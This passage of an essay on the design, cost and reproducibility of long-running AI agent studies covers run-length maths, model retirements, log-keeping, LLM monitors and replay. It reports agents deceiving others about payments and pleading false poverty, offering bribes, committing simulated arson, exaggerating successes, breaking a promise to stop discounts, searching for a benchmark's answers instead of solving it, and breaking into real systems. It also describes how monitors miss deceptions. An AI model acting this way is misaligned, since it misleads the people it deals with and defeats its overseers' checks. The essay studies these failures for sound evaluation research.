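Agents in the field can also lose real money, and the possible losses are hard to predict. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 at one of Andon Labs' vending machines held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that it had promised $493,345 of goods for $40. It asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders. All seven machines had sold about $14,000 of goods by then, so honouring this one promotion would have cost about 35 times their combined sales.

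The café in Stockholm lost money for months under its first manager. Petersson's chart of its profits left out fixed costs, so the full loss was probably larger than the figure he gave. The café also has to pay its human baristas, however cheap the agent is.

Someone has to watch for such mistakes. The AI Village's operators have to read each message that an agent wants to send to a stranger, because the agents often overestimated how useful their messages would be or didn't consider whether they would be useful. Messages to other AI agents need no approval, which keeps the number of requests down.

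In 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines and could still check almost every customer conversation by hand. It also reviewed emails before they went out, and blocked one in which an agent tried to license language algorithms from MIT for a customer who falsely claimed to have a million dollars. But agents also write to each other, reason in text and call tools, which produces more text than any team could read. Andon Labs used language models as live monitors to read short, overlapping stretches of the record as it appeared, and periodically gave longer stretches to a stronger model. To save money, it showed the live monitors only part of what the agent saw, so they often couldn't tell whether the agent's statements were true.

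In 2026, test agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems. Containment then became a larger part of supervision, and Anthropic reported that August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted its external cyber evaluations.

### What cheaper tokens would not change

A fall in token prices would reduce the cost of the agent, the simulated customers and the models that monitor the agent, but not wages, rent, stock or the time experts need to grade a paper. For example, a month of one Village agent at $670 plus 20 hours of log reading at $50 an hour comes to $1,670. If token and infrastructure costs both fell by 90%, the total would still be $1,067. When tokens get cheaper, teams also tend to run stronger models for longer.

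Cheaper models could replace some of the human work, but how much is uncertain. In the research trials, the AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found. It also rejected both papers, but both were bad, so it is unclear whether it recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper. A team could test this cheaply by giving the reviewer some good papers too.

### Longer runs or more runs?

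Suppose a team wants to estimate an agent's average daily profit and can pay for n runs of m days each. Starting a run has a fixed cost c₀, which includes setting up the environment and grading the result. Each day costs a further c₁ for model calls and supervision. The total cost is

C = n(c₀ + c₁m).

Let σ_b² be the variance of the true daily average between runs, and σ_w² the variance between days within a run. If days within a run are independent, the variance of the study's overall average is

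V = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

More runs shrink both terms, but longer runs shrink only the second. With a fixed budget, n must equal C/(c₀ + c₁m), which gives

V = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)(c₀ + c₁m)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on m: σ_b²c₁m, which grows with longer runs, and σ_w²c₀/m, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best length is therefore

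m = √((c₀/c₁) × (σ_w²/σ_b²)).

Runs should be long if they are expensive to start or if profits vary a lot from day to day. They should be short if extra days are expensive or if runs differ a lot from each other.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a run costs $2,000 to start and $100 a day. Daily profit has a standard deviation of $60 within a run, and true average daily profit has a standard deviation of $30 across runs. The best run length is √(20 × 4), or about nine days. The table compares this length with other ways to spend at most $60,000.

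| Days per run | Number of runs | Standard error of average daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | $12.70 |
| 4 | 25 | $8.50 |
| 9 | 20 | $8.10 |
| 30 | 12 | $9.20 |
| 100 | 5 | $13.70 |

Five runs of 100 days give a less precise estimate than 28 runs of one day, even though they contain almost 18 times as many days. Between 4 and 30 days, however, the exact length of a run makes little difference. A team can only guess the two variances before it has made several runs, so it helps that a moderately wrong guess will do little harm.

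In the same example, 17 month-long runs of each of two models would cost $170,000. Using 22 nine-day runs of each would give the same precision for about $128,000.

The formula partly justifies running field deployments for a long time. Opening a café is expensive, so it makes sense to keep it open for a while. If a café cost $50,000 to open and $500 a day to run, and the variances were as above, the best length would be 20 days. After that, the money would be better spent on opening a second café. In a simulation, where starting a run costs almost nothing, the best length is usually only a few days.

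The derivation assumes days are independent. If consecutive days had a correlation of 0.8, nine days would carry less information than two independent days, and the best length in the first example would rise from nine days to about 13.

It also assumes that every day is equally relevant, which makes it useless for questions about late behaviour. A team that wants to know whether an agent still follows its instructions in the fourth week learns nothing directly from any number of nine-day runs. Every run has to last four weeks, so the team can choose only the number of runs. This is common because researchers often run agents for weeks to see drift and compounding errors. A team should decide whether it is measuring an average or a late change before it chooses a run length.

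### Smaller models and pilots

One obvious way to save money is to use a cheaper model. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cheaper models sometimes do just as well. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30 percent, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

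A smaller model's average profit is weak evidence of a larger model's profit. Even the variance may differ, since models in the same vending simulation have differed fourfold in how much their results vary. A cheap model is most useful for testing the environment, such as checking whether the simulated suppliers answer their email and whether the software logs everything.

Reducing the amount of reasoning is a milder change. Kirgis and colleagues first piloted both research questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off. The pilots had the same main failings as the full runs, though they were worse at writing and at reading the literature. The team saved days of grading by not sending the pilot results to the outside experts. In this case, the cheaper runs gave an early sign of the main result, but two questions are too few to assume that they generally will.

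Pilots also catch faults before they become expensive. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues paid for many runs before discovering that one of their scaffolds had leaked test data to the agent, and they had to discard its results. Reading a few logs first might have revealed the leak. Faults in an agent's behaviour are harder to fix. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' pilots explored too little, so the researchers told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but allowed a helper agent to waive the rule. The personality agent still stopped exploring after five hours.

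For most questions, a sensible plan is to use short pilots to fix the set-up and estimate costs, then enough medium-length runs to estimate the average, and a few long runs to look for unexpected behaviour that appears late. If such behaviour appears, measuring its rate will take more long runs.

### Can the first week predict the rest?

A team could save a lot if the first week of a run predicted how it would end, and some results suggest that it might. In Emergence World, all the agents in the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns died within seven days. In the research trials, both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

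In other runs, a forecast from early results would have been wrong. The agent Kade committed no violations in the mixed town until day 10, after another agent had burned down Kade's home twice. In the original Vending-Bench, one agent did nothing useful for hundreds of messages and then recovered. Akkil and colleagues published only one run of each town, so nobody can yet use their data to check whether first-week results predict final results across runs of the same town.

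Even a good prediction saves less than one might expect. Suppose the first week's result has a correlation of r with the final result. A team makes n full runs and some one-week runs, so that it has N first weeks in total. It uses the full runs to learn how first weeks relate to final results, then applies this to all N. The variance of the estimated average final result is roughly

σ²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N],

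where σ² is the variance of final results between runs. With r = 0.8, ten month-long runs and 14 one-week runs give about the same precision as 16 month-long runs. They take 398 days of agent time instead of 480, a saving of 17 percent. At r = 0.5, there is practically no saving. If each run also costs $2,000 to start, as in the earlier example, the mixed design is more expensive than the 16 full runs ($87,800 against $80,000).

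The correlation is hard to measure. If five full runs show a correlation of 0.8, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.3 to 0.99. A convincing test would settle on a forecasting rule using one set of runs, then apply it unchanged to new ones. The rule would also need retesting for each new model, because a model that fails late may look just like a reliable one in its first week.

### Stopping early without fooling oneself

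A team can also save money by stopping once the answer is clear, but it has to set the stopping rule in advance. Suppose two models are equally good, and a team tests for a difference up to five times, at equal intervals, stopping as soon as p is below 0.05. Its chance of reporting a false difference rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent, because each additional test can produce a false positive.

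Stricter thresholds solve this. With two tests, one halfway and one at the end, a threshold of about 0.029 at each keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5 percent. A team could plan 20 runs of each model and test after ten. If the models truly differ by one standard deviation, the team can stop halfway about half the time and will use about 15 runs of each on average, instead of the 17 needed for a single test. If they don't differ, it will nearly always need all 20. Testing in two stages also takes longer, because the second batch of month-long runs can't start until the first has finished. Both models need to run in each batch so that changes in the environment between batches affect them equally.

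The savings are larger when one occurrence is enough to answer the question. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 10 percent of runs, a team needs 29 runs. If it makes them one at a time and stops at the first occurrence, it needs fewer than ten on average. But it can then claim only that the behaviour happens, not how often. A first occurrence in the third run, for example, does not establish a rate of one in three.

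Changing the end date partway through causes a similar problem. Kirgis and colleagues allowed five days, then added a sixth after an AI reviewer rejected the agents' drafts. The team wanted to see the best the agents could do, and it reported the change. Since the papers failed anyway, the extra day cannot have caused the negative result. But if the sixth day had produced an acceptable paper, readers would have wondered whether the team would have kept extending the deadline until one appeared.

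Rules for ending a hopeless run early need the same care. A run can end when the simulated business goes bankrupt, as in Vending-Bench. Stopping a run after a hundred useless messages would save money but miss the occasional recovery. A team that does this should report those runs as stopped early and count them in the results, because leaving them out would make the agent look better than it is.

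### Studying one part of a large system

Some questions can be answered without a long run or a large group of agents. In *You Don't Need Big Compute to Research Big Systems*, Elliott (2026) argues that researchers can often study a large system of agents by reproducing only the part that interests them. For example, to learn whether an agent would report a group of misbehaving agents, a researcher can give one agent a written history in which it has already taken part in the misbehaviour. A small experiment can also make causes easier to identify, because fewer things change at once.

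Elliott offers an argument, not an experiment, but it applies well to many events in weeks-long studies. For example, Claudius went back to giving discounts within days of promising to stop. Researchers could write notes that describe three weeks of discounts and a promise to end them, give the notes to a few hundred fresh copies of the agent, and have a customer ask each one for a discount. At a few cents or dollars per copy, they could measure how often the copies keep the promise and which changes to the notes' wording affect that rate.

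This works less well when the result depends on the history itself. Notes written by a researcher may leave out what made the real agent give in, and an agent may notice that the history is not its own. Elliott also accepts that questions about a whole system, or about how its levels affect each other, require building the system. Testing a single agent would not have produced the romance and arson of Flora and Mira. For cases in between, researchers can save the state of a long run just before the event they want to study and start many short continuations from there. Each copy then has a real history, and researchers don't pay for the earlier weeks again.

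## What can still be checked after a model has been retired?

After a developer retires a model, other researchers can no longer repeat a study on it, but they can still recompute the results if the logs are public. They can also run the study on a newer model, though doing so would answer a different question. A model can be retired soon after a study ends. Emergence World, a simulated town, ran from late March to mid-April 2026, and xAI retired one of the study's four models on 15 May, the same month the paper appeared.

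### Three kinds of check

| Check | What it can reveal | What it needs | After the model's retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the results from the same logs | Counting errors, doubtful definitions, misread events | The logs and the method of analysis | Still possible |
| Rerun the same protocol with the same model | Whether the first result was typical | The model, the scaffold and a similar environment | Impossible unless someone can still run the model |
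| Test the same claim with another model | Whether the claim holds more widely | A comparable set-up | Still possible |

Anyone with the logs from Emergence World could resolve some of the paper's inconsistencies by recounting the arsons and deceptions, without access to any of the models. Akkil and colleagues attribute 28 arsons in the mixed town to the agent Flora in a table of violations, but 56 in their account of the arson campaign. They also report 12 confirmed deceptions in that town, but attribute ten to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which makes 13.

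Readers can sometimes find an error without the logs. Akkil and colleagues define "collapse" as fewer than half of the agents still operating before the end of the run. All ten agents died in the GPT-5-mini town, yet it is labelled "dysfunction", which they define as requiring an intact population. The mixed town, with only three survivors, also meets the definition of collapse but has a different label. Correcting the labels would improve the description of these five towns, but it would not show how a second GPT-5-mini town would end.

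Researchers can test a claim about a specific model only by rerunning that model. For example, evidence for the claim that towns run by Grok 4.1 Fast usually destroy themselves has to come from Grok 4.1 Fast. Researchers can use any set of models to test a broader claim, such as the claim that long simulations reveal differences that short tests miss.

### Names that change their meaning

A model snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. OpenAI has offered GPT-5-mini both as a snapshot, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, and under the undated name gpt-5-mini. A model's developer can later point an undated name at a newer version. Akkil and colleagues report only the undated name, so readers have to infer which version ran. They can probably do so correctly, because OpenAI lists only one snapshot next to that name.

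Some model names are meant to point to different models over time. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A team that started a two-month run under that name in April would have changed models partway through without editing its own code.

Developers also differ in how they handle requests to retired models. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired Claude model fail with an error. According to xAI's *Migration Guides*, requests to the retired Grok 4.1 Fast are automatically redirected to Grok 4.3 so that customers' software doesn't break. Google also redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to version 3.1 when it shut the model down in March.

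Redirection keeps a business's chatbot working, but it is dangerous for research because it can lead to a false replication, whereas an error would only waste a few minutes. Someone who downloaded Emergence World's settings after 15 May and ran the Grok town would have got ten agents running on Grok 4.3, with no error message. The first sign of the change might have been the bill, since xAI charges the newer model's prices.

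A team can protect itself by storing both the model name it requested and the name the service returns with each answer. It can also check for retirements automatically, because OpenAI's list of available models has an optional field for the shutdown date.

### Which of Emergence World's models are left?

In early December 2026, three of the four models were apparently still in service, though one had only days left.

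| Model | Identifier in the paper | Status in early December 2026 | Replacement suggested by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | claude-sonnet-4-6@default | In service, with no retirement before 17 February 2027 | No retirement announced; Anthropic has a guide for moving to Sonnet 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | gemini-3-flash-preview | Apparently in service, with no known shutdown date | Gemini 3.5 Flash, itself since replaced |
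| GPT-5-mini | gpt-5-mini | Due to shut down on 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning | Retired on 15 May 2026 | Grok 4.3 with reasoning off |

The status of Gemini 3 Flash is the least certain. Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed no shutdown date for it in June. Neither Google's release notes up to mid-October nor the notes from 27 October to 3 December in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* include one. Claude's retirement date depends on the platform. The suffix "@default" suggests that the team used the model through Google Cloud, which may have its own retirement schedule.

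The mixed town can no longer be rerun exactly because three of its ten agents ran on a Grok model that has been retired. The Claude and Gemini towns can still be repeated, and so can the GPT-5-mini town until 11 December.

Some models used in older studies are no longer available. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which ran Anthropic's office shop in Project Vend, was retired on 19 February 2026, exactly a year after its snapshot date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both tested in the original Vending-Bench, have also been retired. Claude Opus 4.8, which spent six days on each of two unpublished research questions, will remain in service until at least 28 May 2027, so other researchers still have time to repeat those trials.

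Developers differ in how much notice they give before retiring a model. OpenAI gives at least six months for its main models, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days, though an older version of its *Model Deprecations*, apparently from autumn 2024, listed a minimum of six months. Google's minimum for preview models, which include Gemini 3 Flash, is two weeks, according to a reply to Vu_Thanh_Tung in the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*. If Emergence World's 15 days are real days, a team that started a new town on the day it received two weeks' notice might not finish before the model was retired.

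Outsiders can also lose access before the original team does. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before. Google said the models were not deprecated, but researchers who had not used them could no longer directly check someone else's Gemini 2.5 study. Google's June page had given 16 October as the earliest shutdown date for these models, but it began redirecting requests for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 1 December, so a published date is a poor basis for planning a long study.

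### What a successor can and cannot tell us

Akkil and colleagues plan for retirements by documenting the closest available successor to each model. This helps anyone running a similar study, but "closest" has no clear meaning. A developer recommends replacements that suit its customers, and a replacement may steal or vote much more or less often than the retired model. Anthropic now recommends Sonnet 5.5 for users of Sonnet 3.7, which is several generations older. Recommendations also go out of date. In June, Google suggested Gemini 3.5 Flash as the replacement for Gemini 3 Flash, but since October it has redirected requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

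The larger problem is that a different result would be hard to interpret. If a Grok 4.3 town survives, the original collapse may have been a fluke, or the difference may be due to changes in Grok, the live news, the web pages or the scaffold.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a successor can settle. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either Grok 4.1 Fast towns collapse in 90 percent of runs, or they collapse in only 10 percent and the published run was unusual. There is an even chance that the successor has inherited the old model's rate. If it hasn't, its own rate is equally likely to be 90 or 10 percent. The probability that one successor town survives is then

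0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30 if the old towns usually collapsed,

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 if they rarely did.

A surviving town run by the successor therefore favours the "fluke" explanation by a factor of only 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. Unlimited runs of the successor would raise this factor only to 3, because we would know the successor's rate exactly but not whether that rate came from the old model. One surviving town run by the old model would favour the "fluke" explanation by a factor of 9.

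A matching result would also be weak evidence. If the Grok 4.3 town collapsed too, this would favour the original finding by a factor of only 2.3. The evidence would be stronger if researchers knew that the two models behave alike, which they can learn only while both are in service. For instance, a team could run several GPT-5-mini towns and several GPT-6.1 Terra towns side by side before 11 December. Similar results would make later work on Terra stronger evidence about the older study, while different results would show that Terra should not be treated as a stand-in.

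### Keeping the weights

A developer can retire a model without deleting its weights, the numbers set during training. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that researchers currently lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. OpenAI and Google make no such commitment on their deprecation pages, though OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown.

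Preserving a retired model's weights keeps a future rerun possible, but it doesn't help outside researchers today because only the developer can run them. The developer may have little interest in paying for a rerun that could embarrass it. Developers would help more by offering occasional research access to retired models, even if only for a few weeks a year at a high price. This wouldn't require the capacity to serve millions of customers, since a researcher might need only five more runs of one town.

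Binksmith writes that agents rarely leave the AI Village, but that some have left because companies shut down their models. The project is meant to show how agents and their culture change over a long period, and shutdowns cut those observations short. The operators have also removed a few agents that struggled with the scaffold or constantly disrupted others.

An analysis of the Village's history should separate these two reasons, because only the removal of disruptive agents biases the record towards well-behaved ones. A company's shutdown date doesn't depend on how one agent behaved in the Village, so those departures only shorten the record. An analyst who studied only agents that had stayed for a year would probably conclude that agents in the Village were more cooperative than they really were.

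Models with open weights can still be run after they are withdrawn, because anyone can keep a copy and use it for as long as suitable hardware exists. The Village includes one such model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It can't process images, so the operators gave it a command line instead of a graphical desktop. In ten years a researcher could still run the same weights with the same kind of command line.

The researcher still couldn't recreate DeepSeek's weeks in the Village, because most of the other agents ran on closed models and the websites will have changed. Large models also need expensive hardware, and the serving software and numerical precision can affect the results. However, open weights remove most obstacles to faithfully rerunning a simulation with one agent and a fixed environment. A study that doesn't need the strongest available model could therefore include at least one open model.

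### What a useful log holds

Since a log may be all that is left of a run, it should record more than what the agent said and did.

| What to record | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and settings, both as requested and as returned | To detect redirects and changed defaults |
| The full prompt at every step | To see what the agent knew when it acted |
| Tool calls and their full results | To tell a lie from an honest report of a wrong result |
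| Times | To establish the order of events and find gaps |
| Errors and repeated attempts | To separate an outage from a failure by the agent |
| Human interventions, including approvals and refusals | To see which results had outside help |
| Scaffold version | To separate changes in the software from changes in behaviour |

The Emergence World software builds a new prompt for every turn from the weather, the other agents' locations, and the agent's own memories, relationships and current needs. The prompt template alone therefore doesn't show what an agent was given. Akkil and colleagues write that a reader can reconstruct any prompt from the template, the agent's role and the state of the world at that turn, but this works only if the logs contain that state for every turn. Storing each finished prompt takes more space but makes reconstruction unnecessary.

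Evaluation reports also need to record the actual value of each setting, because defaults can change. The paper gives the temperature as "vendor-default". Some services are removing the temperature setting altogether. Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and a request that includes it now returns an error. A future researcher may therefore be unable to set the old value even if the paper states it.

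Timestamps in the log helped to expose a false statement in the mixed town. The agent Genome announced that it had sent another agent one credit, but the log shows a failed transfer two seconds earlier, when Genome's balance was too low. If the log had recorded only messages and successful payments, the announcement might have looked like an honest mistake about an earlier payment.

Human decisions in field deployments are easy to miss. Any reader can find the Village operators' messages in the group chat, but the operators also approve or refuse requests to contact strangers, and a refusal can change an agent's plans for the rest of the week. Instructions can also differ by model. Gemini agents, for example, are told not to make more than one tool call in a response, so their tool use is not directly comparable with that of the other agents.

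Even a thorough log has gaps that researchers cannot fill. Several developers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a link in a log may lead to a website that no longer exists. Binksmith suggests that researchers use the Village's records to find out which agents exaggerate their successes most. To do that, they need to know whether the agents' websites and other products worked at the time. A saved copy or screenshot of each page would preserve that evidence.

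### Two public collections of logs

The AI Village has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The operators write that the agents produce far more than the small team can read. Outsiders could study how cooperation changed over time, or whether the agents followed their developers' published guidelines. The collection is valuable because it covers many models and goals, but it records only one Village with a changing scaffold, so a pattern in it may come from that particular history.

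Akkil and colleagues released prompts, settings and anonymised logs for Emergence World, along with the records of votes, proposals and tool calls behind their main tables. With these, readers can check most of what the paper reports about the five published towns. But the release covers only the "representative" runs, so readers can't use it to check the team's statement that repeated runs had the same broad outcome.

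The paper doesn't explain how the team chose the representative runs. Readers get a fair picture if the team picked the run closest to each model's average, but picking the runs with the clearest stories would exaggerate the differences between models. A team can do this in good faith, since a dramatic run can easily seem like the best illustration of what a model is like. Releasing every run would let readers check whether the chosen ones are typical.

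### Reading a log is also a measurement

Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label all 70,489 actions because there were too many for anyone to read closely. The model received the actions in batches of 50 and marked violations in several categories, including deception. The team then checked every deception flag against the town's records of payments, balances, votes and proposals.

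| Town | Flags for deception | Confirmed | False | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29 | 29, including 11 from declared experiments | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 50 | 14 | 17 |

Most of the confirmed cases were false claims of poverty. In the Grok town, an agent named Mira told others that it was dying and needed one credit, while its account held about 15. A transcript alone doesn't show whether an agent's plea for money is true, so the team needed the payment records to check.

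The deception flags were much less reliable in some towns than in others. Before the check, the Claude town had 29 flags and the mixed town had 28. All 29 held up in the Claude town, but only 12 did in the mixed town. Another nine flags in the mixed town could not be checked, and even if all of them were real deceptions, its total would be 21. If the team had published the raw flags, readers would have wrongly concluded that the two towns were about equally deceptive.

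Many false flags came from agents complaining about real thefts and fires, which the classifier treated as made up. It received only 50 actions at a time, so the theft may often have been in an earlier batch. It would therefore flag more "deception" in a violent town even if the agents there were honest. It also mislabelled offers to pay for votes as deception, though these may be wrong without being lies.

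The results also depend on what a researcher counts as one deception, and the same log can support a count of 29, 18 or about six. Eleven of the 29 Claude flags came from two experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims to see whether others would check them. Akkil and colleagues set these aside, which leaves 18. They also point out that one false plea sent to five agents counts as five flags, and that the 29 flags come from only about six episodes.

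Some of the verdicts are open to dispute. The team classed the boast "I rewrote the ledger" as uncheckable, explaining that it left no trace because no tool can alter the ledger. But if no tool can alter the ledger, the boast was false, and a stricter auditor could have counted it as a deception.

Checking the flags shows how many were wrong, but not how many deceptions the classifier missed. Akkil and colleagues describe their counts as lower bounds. For nine batches, the request to the classifier failed and the software marked all 50 actions in the batch as innocent. The classifier also saw only the first 300 characters of each action's details. It did flag every punch, theft and arson, but those are easier to recognise than a subtle lie because they have their own tools.

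To estimate how many deceptions the classifier missed, someone would have to read a random sample of the 70,408 actions it did not flag for deception. If they read 500 and found no deception, the true share could still be as high as 0.6 percent by the rule of three. That would be about 420 missed deceptions, more than eight times the number confirmed. Sampling only messages and public posts would be more efficient, since other actions, such as walking to the library, are unlikely to involve lying.

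The team's separate check for bribery found far more offers than confirmed deals. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns the team could confirm only two bought votes and no completed bribes. The town would therefore seem much more corrupt if judged by offers rather than by confirmed payments.

### Tools for reading logs

Newer tools make this kind of reading much faster. Docent, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, uses language models to search, summarise and group transcripts to answer a researcher's question. Inspect Scout does something similar for logs from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software. When Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used automated log reading on their large set of benchmark runs, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark itself on Hugging Face instead of solving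 the task.

These tools work best for finding passages that a person then reads. If a tool flags a specific step as cheating, anyone can look at that step and disagree. Using the tool's counts as results is riskier, because its errors can differ from one model or environment to another, as they did in Emergence World. A team that reports such counts should check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged actions in every condition and publish the error rates.

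Providers also retire the language models that teams use to read logs. Releasebot reports that since 1 December 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which no longer has a temperature setting. Akkil and colleagues had used the older model at temperature 0, so outsiders can't repeat their classification through that service. They also planned to use it to label how each town ended, and will now need another model. The checks against the payment records avoid this problem because they don't use a model. For labels that require one, a team can publish the label for every action or use an open-weight model that others can run.

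The place where a team stores its logs can disappear too. OpenAI made its dashboard for evaluations read-only and scheduled it to close on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its only copy there had to export it before then. A copy in a plain file format is safer because it doesn't depend on the company being studied.

### Privacy and selective release

Logs from field deployments contain more information about real people than logs from a simulated town. Village agents have email accounts and receive messages from strangers. Few of the viewers who wrote in the group chat in 2025 would have expected researchers to study their messages years later. Logs may also contain passwords or access tokens, which agents often print while they work.

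Removing private details can make a log harder to check. If an operator deletes a customer's emails to a shop agent, nobody can tell whether the agent lied about what the customer had ordered. Replacing each name with a consistent code keeps more of the evidence, though people may still be recognisable from what they wrote. For sensitive logs, a team could let a few outside researchers read the originals under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings.

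A team that can't release everything can still show that it hasn't picked only the convenient parts. It can publish a list of all its runs, including failed ones, with dates and main outcomes. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of each log when the run ends. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. If the team releases the log years later, readers can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the file since the run ended. A matching hash doesn't prove that the log was complete in the first place.

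### How often would it happen again?

Even a complete and accurate log can't show how often its events would recur. Only one Grok town has been published, so almost any collapse rate remains plausible, however closely people read its log. While the model was in service, anyone with enough money could have run ten more towns to estimate the rate better. Running new towns and restarting the old one from a saved state both require the model.

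The unpublished runs by Akkil and colleagues are therefore more valuable than they were in April. Other researchers can still produce their own runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but unless xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast again, the team's existing runs are probably the only evidence there will ever be of how often a town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents collapses.

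## Can a run be replayed or continued from a saved state?

Researchers can't repeat a run of a hosted model exactly, but they can hold parts of the environment constant. They can also save a run at a chosen moment and start many continuations from it.

| Technique | What it stores | What stays constant | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a fixed seed | Program, starting state and seed | The rules and the sequence of random draws | The model's own choices still vary |
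| Recorded responses | Each tool call and its result | What the agent sees, as long as it repeats the recorded calls | The agent makes a call with no recorded result |
| Saved state | Files, running programs, databases and the agent's memory | The situation at one moment | Anything outside the copy, such as what customers remember |
| Fork continued in simulation | A saved state from a real deployment | The history up to the fork | Simulated people replace the real ones after the fork |

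### Simulators with a fixed seed

A simulator with a fixed seed produces the same breakdowns and customer arrivals every time if the agent acts the same way, but the agent usually doesn't. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), an agent's step is reproducible only if five things stay the same: the model's weights, the text it receives, the method of picking tokens, the state of the random number generator used to pick them, and the numerical behaviour of the computer. A customer of a hosted model fully controls only the text.

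*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents on invented financial cases, such as a suspicious transaction or a trade with a negative price. Models on local computers worked through each case eight times at temperature 0 with the same seed. Qwen 2.5 7B reached the same decision all eight times in each of 50 compliance cases, but GPT-OSS 20B did so in 86 percent of them.

The world around the agent is easier to hold constant than the agent itself. In *MicroVerse* (2026), a survival simulation, the same actions and seed always lead to the same result, so researchers can replay a recorded list of actions. But an agent that doesn't answer within a fixed time waits out that turn, so a slow server can change a new run even when the seed is the same.

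A seed also has no effect on data the simulator fetches from outside, such as Emergence World's live news and New York weather. Akkil and colleagues suggest switching those feeds off to make runs repeatable, but this changes the published conditions because agents without news have less to react to. Another option is to store the weather and news and replay them in later towns, which works because the agents' actions don't affect either feed. Web searches are harder to store because the agents choose their own search terms.

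### Recorded responses

Software can replay a run by intercepting each tool call and returning a recorded response instead of contacting the real service. This costs little and avoids emailing strangers again, but it works only until the agent makes a call that isn't in the recording. If each call had a 99.9 percent chance of matching a recorded one, a run of 2,000 calls, about as long as one in Vending-Bench 2, would have only a 14 percent chance of finishing without an unmatched call.

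The real share of matching calls is probably much lower. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each case three times, with at most five turns per attempt. It reached the same decision every time in 84 percent of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26 percent. Order doesn't matter if the replay software looks up each result by the content of the call. But in 44 percent of cases, at least one attempt used a tool that another hadn't, so a recording of one attempt could not have supplied the result of every call in the others.

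Khatchadourian points out that a replay needs an explicit rule for calls that don't match the recording, such as forbidding them. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes software that replays recorded sessions to measure server load, and forces the model to choose the tools in the recording. The replays closely match the originals, partly because of this constraint. When GLM-5.3 chose freely, it sometimes picked a different tool at the same step. Replays with forced choices can therefore be used to test servers, but they don't show what an agent would do.

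*NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has a mode that returns the model's recorded answers as well as the recorded tool results. A team can use this mode to check whether a new version of its scaffold still handles the old run, but it provides no new information about the model. *NovaFabric* does not claim to replay hosted models exactly.

A more ambitious rule is to have a second language model invent the missing result. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past calls and results, and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one.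 It wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6 percent of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5 percent when the second model had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

A believable result can still be wrong. If the simulator reports that a test passed when the real code would have failed it, the agent continues, relying on that false result. The simulator in this study could avoid some of these errors by running commands on the copied code. Williams and colleagues also note that the original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, which is likely to happen in a run of several weeks.

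### Saved states

A team can also save the whole state of a run and restore it later. *DeltaBox* (2026) does this for a sandbox, an isolated computer in which an agent works. It can return to an earlier state within milliseconds, or start many copies from one saved state, each with its own private files. *Planarian* (2026) does the same for remote services that the agent's calls have changed, even if a service has no function for saving its state. Neither system can undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read.

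For chance events to repeat as well, the saved state has to include the random number generator. *One Life to Learn* (2025) stores the generator's state with each snapshot of its simulated world, so a restored world produces the same random outcomes as the original.

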